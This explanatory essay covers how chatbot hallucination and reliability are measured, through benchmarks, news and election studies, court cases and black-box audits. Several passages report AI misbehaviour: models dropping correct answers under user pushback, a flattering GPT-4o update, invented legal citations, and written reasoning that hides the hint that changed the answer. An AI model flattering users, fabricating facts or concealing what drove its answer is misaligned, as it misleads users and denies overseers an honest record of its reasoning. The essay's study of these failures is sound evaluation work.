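The best closed models are more accurate than the best open-weight ones. Kimi K3 got 46% of the v1 questions right, while Claude Fable 5, which came out about a month earlier, got 65%.

Size probably explains some of this gap. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tend to answer more questions correctly. But a larger model isn't necessarily better at abstaining when it would be wrong. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported a higher net score for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, than for versions of Kimi K2 with a trillion. Llama 3.1's hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest at the time. The Decoder noted that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with nine billion parameters, also beat much larger models.

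Hallucination rates vary about as widely among open-weight models as among closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b guessed too often. Jackson and colleagues considered it less reliable than the closed Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was about as accurate and had a hallucination rate of 26%. But in spring 2026, the open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro had one of the lowest rates of any model, at 25%. Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, had a rate of 39%, similar to the 36% of the closed Claude Opus 4.7.

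Comparing models from the same maker is more informative, because it can hold openness constant. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both have open weights and about a trillion parameters, but Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 65% for K2.5 to 39% for K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both closed, and the rate fell from 92% to 51%. OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 differ in openness, but both guessed a lot. These few pairs are not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the maker's training choices matter much more than whether it releases the weights, as the theory predicts.

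Two other leading open-weight models in mid-2026 were GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. They scored 51 and 44 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, against 57 for Kimi K3. These scores are not a reliable guide to hallucination rates, because gpt-oss-120b did well on an earlier version of the index but badly on AA-Omniscience.

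The evidence on fully open models is weaker. Ai2's PopQA scores for Olmo and Apertus don't measure how often the models guess. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is also nearly 90 times as large as the largest Olmo 3, so if Olmo 3 knew fewer facts, that would be very weak evidence about the effect of publishing its training data. A fair comparison would need a closed model of similar size, trained on a similar amount of text and with the same reward for abstaining.

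A low hallucination rate in a small model can also be misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on v1 in September 2026, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it presumably got this rate by declining to answer most of them.

### Tests that supply the facts

AA-Omniscience tests memory, but many people use chat models to work on a document they already have. The company Vectara tests this by asking models to summarise a text and checking whether the summaries contain anything the text doesn't support. CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many of these models, reports that GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 9.3% of cases on Vectara's test and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.0%. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had the higher hallucination rate, at 86% compared with 36% for Opus 4.7.

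A model that guesses when it doesn't know an obscure fact may still summarise documents accurately. Summarising requires it to stick to the text, and rarely to recognise a gap in its own memory.

GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, is harder. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and a reply passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria. In Artificial Analysis's version, each model attempts every task five times. GPT-6 Astra passed 31% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27%. That gain is modest, given that Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was little more than half of Sol's. Replies can also fail because of omissions or faulty reasoning, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented something.

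### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and of a smaller model, Luna. OpenAI tested them on three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the replies for false claims.

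Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others.

OpenAI measured both the share of claims that were false and the share of replies with at least one false claim. These figures can differ widely. If 2% of claims are false and a reply contains 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

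Despite this improvement, Sol's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 92%, six points worse than GPT-5.5's. The two tests may have used different versions of Sol, since OpenAI kept the July version in some products. But both results could be right even for the same version, because a model that has learned more facts will make fewer errors in ordinary conversation, even if it still rarely abstains when it lacks the answer.

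OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. The company's launch post on 3 September 2026 reported that Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that the figure had changed to 2% within hours. By the next day it was 4.2% again. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run.

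Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. If there were 500 independent items, the 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 points either way, so much of the drop to 2% could be chance. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, which would make chance a poor explanation.

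The 4.2% also isn't comparable with Astra's 51% on AA-Omniscience, because the 51% leaves out every question the model got right. Judging by its net score, Astra answered about a fifth of all AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. That is still far above 4.2%, probably because the questions are so hard.

### From test scores to everyday use

These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot will be wrong for an ordinary user. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and OpenAI warns that its prompt sets are deliberately difficult and don't reflect average use. Most everyday questions are easier, so error rates should be lower. But AA-Omniscience includes an explicit instruction for models to abstain when they aren't confident. Few users give that instruction, so a model may guess more readily in a normal conversation than on the test.

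The leading model also varied by subject, so a hospital and a law firm could have chosen different models from the same results. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

A model with search tools can look up facts missing from its memory. Artificial Analysis argues that memory still matters, since a model needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right thing. In its example, a user asks about "MCP", and a model with no stored knowledge of the Model Context Protocol searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of questions right but often abstained, may suit products with search, because it can detect when it needs to look something up. AA-Omniscience doesn't test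 this, since it gives the models no tools.

Settings can greatly affect any score. OpenAI said in its launch post for Astra that it reported the highest score the model reached at any level of reasoning effort, so users at lower settings may get worse answers. On ARC-AGI-3, a test from the Arc Prize Foundation, Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

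Independent testers have to make choices of this kind too. Anthropic's safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, and Artificial Analysis let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer them instead. Counting those questions as abstentions would have lowered both Fable 5's accuracy and its hallucination rate. The effect can be large in some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers another tester, Vals AI, which used graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures.

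Test questions may also end up in a model's training data, which would let it memorise the answers. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps most of its questions private and publishes a sample that developers can use. When v1.1 came out, models' scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This shows that the sample is representative, but it isn't evidence against memorisation, because no model could have trained on the public copies yet. If future models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, they have probably seen the answers.

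## Studies of chatbots in use: news, elections, courts and users' trust

AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools, but most people use finished products, which often include them. Broadcasters, charities and researchers have therefore tested these products, usually with questions an ordinary user might ask.

### News and public facts

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest studies of chatbots' news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing and other criteria. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Advanced Television repeated that figure in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public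 service media* (July 2026).

The 45% figure covers sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not a hallucination rate. Library Learning Space reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. An entirely true answer could therefore count as a failure because it named no source.

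Gemini raised the average a lot. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 76% of its answers had significant problems, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the average without Gemini would be about 34%. Most of Gemini's failures seem to have been about sourcing, since 72% of its answers misattributed something or gave no source. Some errors were factual, such as Perplexity's claim that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

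The study's main weakness is that the graders had a stake in the result. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and poor results for chatbots help its case. This hardly matters when grading a false statement about Czech law, but it matters more when deciding whether an attribution is misleading, which takes more judgement.

The figures are also hard to read as a trend. The BBC's first, smaller study in February 2025 found problems in 51% of answers. The second study found them in 45%, but it added many countries and languages, so the drop doesn't measure progress. A comparison with the BBC's earlier results did find some improvement. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In mid-2026 the old figures were still the ones in circulation, and they describe products that predate several generations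 of models.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tried to solve this problem through repeated testing. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI trust benchmark, staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. Staff then graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

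The models were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent between attempts, and one stopped answering coherently.

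A one-off test can easily miss this last kind of fault. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while one who asks daily for ten weeks should see about 14 wrong answers. A user who gets a wrong answer has no way of knowing that the chatbot would have answered correctly the next day.

Full Fact can't tell from the answers alone why they changed. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The search tool may also have returned different pages, or the company may have switched models. The report used only 22 questions, all for a British audience, so it is better evidence that these faults exist than of how common they are.

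In an earlier investigation, the charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months when it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots got some of these right a few days later, but repeated some false claims after Full Fact had published articles debunking them. Full Fact deliberately chose subjects on which false information was already circulating, so this too is a count of failures in difficult conditions.

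### Questions from voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics, such as how and where to vote, were wrong or outdated. The rate varied widely by chatbot, with about one in three answers wrong or outdated for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven got the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

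Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is a fair concern, but the non-profit replied that it got comparable results through the website, which weakens the objection considerably. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Other studies reported very different error rates. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an AI-written comparison of news coverage, found figures from 5.1% to almost 40% in eight outlets. The 5.1% and the 14% come from the same October test. The 5.1% is the error rate for all the voter questions, and the 14% is the rate for only those about logistics, so a study that asked more about logistics would have reported a higher rate for the same chatbots.

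The highest figures come from Forum AI, a start-up led by Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI's researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on many news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% is even less a measure of hallucination than the EBU's 45%, since an answer could fail because the grader rated a source poorly. The grader was Forum AI's own AI model, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Anthropic asked to see the underlying data in response. Without that data, it's hard to know how many of the failures a human expert would have agreed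 with.

The think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies in the Scottish election. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, in the newsletter anchorchange, reports that the services gave misinformation on 34% of the questions, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. Some also said that voters needed ID at the polling station, which is true for UK Parliament elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections. Full Fact noticed the same mistake of applying one nation's rules to another.

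The error rate also depends on where researchers test. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) collected 400 responses from each of six leading models. The prompts concerned ten US states, which ISD chose partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. A chatbot is more likely to repeat an outdated rule for these states than for one whose rules have stayed the same for years. An error rate from such a sample would probably be higher than the average voter would encounter, though voters in those states may have the most need to ask.

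People who ask the same question may not get the same answer. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the US non-profit States United tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search with common questions about registration, dates, polling places and candidates. It found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. CyberScoop adds that the testers used two kinds of Google account, one in private browsing mode and one with a history of visits to election-sceptic websites. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project in which three researchers are studying such differences more systematically, but they consider it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

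### When the user disagrees

Most of these tests grade only the first answer, but a model may abandon a correct answer later in the conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (November 2026) reported on research backed by UNESCO and University College London. All 15 models in the study abandoned accurate climate answers after users pushed back, and their accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%.

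This is good evidence that no maker in the study had eliminated sycophancy, but the finding that all 15 models gave way doesn't show how often each one does. If each model yielded on only 5% of claims and the testers tried 100 claims, a given model would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of yielding at least once, and the chance that all 15 did would still be about 91%. The result would also be the same if the models yielded nearly every time. Comparing products would require the share of claims on which each model gave way and the number of challenges it took. Data on how the models respond to true corrections would also help, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on a test like this but be very frustrating to use.

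The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The company explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good. None of the company's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Users may have enjoyed the flattery, which would explain why the user trial missed the problem.

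OpenAI's explanation fits the theory that preference training rewards agreement. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users noticed the flattery within days, but they could not have learned about the new reward by chatting with the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining GPT-4o without the extra reward to see whether the flattery went away.

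### Invented citations in court

Courts provide some of the clearest examples of people acting on false answers. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. In 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025. It includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve non-existent citations, but false quotations from real judgments also count. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves.

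The database records harm that a court noticed. It leaves out invented citations nobody caught, those a lawyer removed before filing, and those the judge corrected without mentioning AI. Each entry may contain one false citation or dozens.

Even a complete count would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. A count of 1,000 bad filings would mean a rate of 0.1% if people had written a million with AI, but 2% if they had written 50,000. A rising count also doesn't show that models are getting worse, since more people may be using them, or judges and opposing lawyers may be checking citations more carefully.

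These cases do involve accountability in Bovens's sense, because a court can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. But the court holds the person who signed the filing responsible, and the company that made the model is normally not a party. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to check their citations, while the company has a much weaker reason to improve the model. The same would be true if the lawyer had used an open model.

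### Why people miss the errors

People often don't check chatbots' answers, even though most chatbots with search supply links and a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two. Reeves reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. A survey by the consumer group Which?, covered by TechRound, found that 51% of UK adults use AI to search the web. Nearly half of those users said they trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. About one in five turned to AI on medical matters and one in eight on legal ones.

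A survey doesn't make clear whether frequent use leads to trust or the reverse. Experiments can separate causes better, and several suggest that how a chatbot answers affects how much people trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style weakens a useful prejudice, the expectation that machines lack intuition and judgement. They also found that giving people a way to verify the answer can restore some scepticism.

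But many people ignore fact-checking tools. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who had such tools available while searching for information with a chatbot. Some participants always checked and others never did, depending on user characteristics. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though this could be because careful people are more likely to consult them.

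Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a chat model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and also reported more trust in AI afterwards.

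The model in these experiments was following instructions to persuade participants, so they did not face ordinary hallucinations. But the experiments show that how informative people find a chatbot can be a poor guide to whether its claims are true. A later correction reversed the effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the model far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

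The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, raises a similar concern about government services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the institute's warning that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement over their own. The institute also found that smaller models often gave comparable results to large closed ones such as ChatGPT at a lower cost. That makes it more realistic for a public body to run a model it controls. The body would still need to check the answers, because it can't rely on citizens to do so.

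### Products that change before the results appear

Studies of real products catch errors that AA-Omniscience is not designed to find, such as a rule from the wrong country, a missing source or a wrong answer that appears only on some days. The studies are much less useful for explaining why these errors happen. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote, the user can't tell whether the model or the search tool caused the error, and the seller would need a different fix for each.

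The product can also change while researchers are testing it. States United collected 497 responses in September and October 2025 and another 402 in January and February 2026. Around 2 February, Google's AI began to answer some questions with only links, more often for elections than for other subjects. When the testers asked why, the AI replied that the change was meant to improve accuracy and reduce hallucinations, and that it also made AI search easier to make money from. This is weak evidence about Google's motives, because a chatbot usually has no access to its maker's reasons and can generate a plausible one.

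ChatGPT was due to start using election data from the non-profit Democracy Works in autumn 2026, according to anchorchange, so tests from the spring may be a poor guide to what voters saw in November. A repeat test could show whether the answers improved, but not whether the improvement came from the new data or from a new model released in the meantime.

To separate them, researchers would have to keep the old model and run it with and without the new data. Open weights let researchers keep the old model, but they don't include the search service, filters or live data that a seller adds. For questions about news and elections, these additions may cause as many errors as the model does.

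## Audits through the paid interface: what outsiders can and cannot verify

An auditor with access only to the paid interface can still run many tests, such as sending a model the same thousand questions every month, posing as different users, comparing the website with the developer interface, or pushing back on correct answers. These tests show how a service behaved during the audit, but it is much harder to find out whether it will behave the same way next month, which model wrote the answers, or why it wrote them.

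### Models that change or disappear

In mid-2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions OpenAI released in March and June. They first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

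But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that neither version could do the task, and that retraining had changed GPT-4's behaviour, meaning which answer it guessed, but not its capability.

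Chen and colleagues later expanded their test to 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. This does not settle the objection, because the new composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Labeling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version of GPT-4. The March score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primes.

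Another task in the expanded study is more convincing. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The correct count could be anything from zero to four, so guessing would be unlikely to give 83.6%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but average answer length fell from over 2,000 characters in the March version to ten in the June version. The March version was probably working through the calculation, and the June version probably wasn't. This could still be a change in the model's behavior rather than its ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little help to a business whose software has stopped working.

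The researchers could have this argument only because OpenAI was still selling both versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as the March version's shutdown date and lists the June version for shutdown on 23 October. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that the October shutdown of old GPT-4 versions went ahead. Chen and colleagues published the models' answers, so anyone can still read them, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection depended on asking the models new questions, which nobody outside OpenAI can now do.

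OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in March 2023 was much more abrupt. The company announced on a Monday that support would end that Thursday. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and considered this an undercount. OpenAI then made a limited-time offer to let researchers apply to keep using the model.

Notice periods have since become longer. OpenAI now promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it gave some versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and cited no such reason in its November 2026 list. Users of the ChatGPT app get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from the app on 13 February. It had already withdrawn the model once, around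 the release of GPT-5, and restored it after paying users complained.

Six months' notice doesn't help a researcher who wants to check a result from two years ago, though it may be enough for a business to switch models. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini appeared in *Nature* in 2026. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October that year and GPT-5-mini on 11 December. In the developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*, some users were most upset about losing models they had spent a long time retraining for their own needs, and one expected to move to an open model.

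### Which model is answering

A company that hosts someone else's model may compress it, change its settings or replace it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check for this from the outside. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights, collects several answers from each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

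The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates:

distance = average similarity within set P + average similarity within set Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Suppose the published weights answer a prompt with "cat" half the time and "car" the other half, but the service always answers "cat". Two random answers from the weights match in 2.5 letter positions on average, two from the service match in 3, and one from each source match in 2.5 on average. The distance is 2.5 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the service also gave each answer half the time, the distance would be 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0. The test can therefore detect a change even if each answer looks normal on its own.

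Even samples from the same distribution differ slightly by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance would produce. One method is to mix the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the auditor can reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

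Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 services from nine companies, all selling versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. A service failed only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed, far more than the test's error rate could explain. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon on three. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together, whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this connection and says nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

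A failed audit doesn't show what the company did or whether the answers got worse. Larger distances were only moderately correlated with larger differences in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39). In one example, three samples from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year for a book, while samples from the published weights gave varying details. Someone who checks answers by asking the same question twice would find this consistency reassuring, even though it doesn't mean the answers are more accurate.

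Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression, retraining or a hidden watermark. Auditing real services was harder because most return text instead of tokens.

The problem can be worse among unofficial resellers, which offer closed models at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They examined three in detail by fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Of the three sellers' 24 model services, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash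 scored 83.8% through the official interface but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but can't prove it, and they don't claim to know whether the sellers meant to deceive anyone.

If an audit uses the maker's own interface as its reference for a closed model, that interface also needs checking. An auditor can check Llama against its published weights, but for GPT or Claude the best available reference is a set of answers saved earlier from the same service. If the new answers differ, the auditor knows that something changed, but not whether the maker updated the model, compressed it or introduced a bug. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer, but they require the seller's cooperation and can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes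 to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

### Faults that come and go

Faults that affect only a small share of requests are very hard to detect from outside. In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that ran the models.

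The first bug began on 5 August and sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. The other two began on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and could exclude the most probable next token from the model's choices.

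The routing bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, and the effects could differ widely between users.

An outside audit would probably have missed the bug in its early weeks. If the bug reduced accuracy on affected requests from 80% to 60%, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would have needed nearly a million independent answers from before the bug and as many again during it. An auditor who happened to be testing during the worst hour would have needed only about 2,600 answers from before the bug and as many from that hour.

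Anthropic could establish the dates and percentages because it had records of its own changes and of where requests went. It could also rule out some causes, and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial, although the account is detailed and unflattering enough to be credible.

Anthropic had trouble finding the bugs even with full access. Its benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' reports helped the company isolate the causes.

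Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn.
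- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words, which made the code worse in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. It had announced the first change inside the product, but initially neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems users were reporting. The underlying models kept their names and the developer interface was unaffected, so an auditor testing the models through that interface would have found nothing wrong. The choice of interface therefore matters in a study, as in the dispute over Claude's answers to voters.

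### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor could learn a lot from this text through the interface alone if it were a complete record of what led to the answer. But the maker may hide it or show only a summary, and even the full text may leave out factors that affected the answer.

In an early example from the prime-number dispute, the March version of GPT-4 was asked whether 19,997 is prime. It listed the primes up to 139, wrote that none of them divides the number, and correctly called it prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the same passage as evidence that the model only pretended to check, because it shows no divisions. The text fits both readings, so it doesn't show whether the model did the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the line between doing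 the calculation and merely asserting the result is unclear.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, avoided this ambiguity by giving models a known reason to change their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign of the hint that had changed it.

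The basic comparison needs only inputs and visible reasoning, so an outsider can repeat it on any service that displays the full text. If the service displays only a summary and the hint is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out. The method also works only for influences the auditor thought to plant. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, for example, nobody has a version of the question with the real cause removed to use for comparison.

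### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than an interface. They distinguish black-box access, through the interface only, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the maker's own tests.

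A chat model accepts far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so an audit can show that the model sometimes fails but not that it never does. The result also depends on which questions the auditor chooses, and a maker who knows them in advance can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Nor can the auditor use the paid interface to test the model separately from its filters.

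An auditor might worry that a model is sycophantic, telling conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Through the interface, they can only try example prompts and compare the answers. With the weights, they could train a second program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the program failed, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics, though the program might be too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

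Their argument is strongest for rare or deliberately hidden failures. For ordinary errors, interface tests can put an upper limit on how often failures occur. If an auditor draws 1,000 questions at random from real use and finds no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 0.3%. Even so, 0.3% of a billion questions is three million errors. The limit applies only to similar questions and to the version of the service the auditor tested.

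*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice. The Claude bugs show that this evidence may hold only for one product, one user or one week. But the basic point is right, and weights alone would not replace tests of the finished product.

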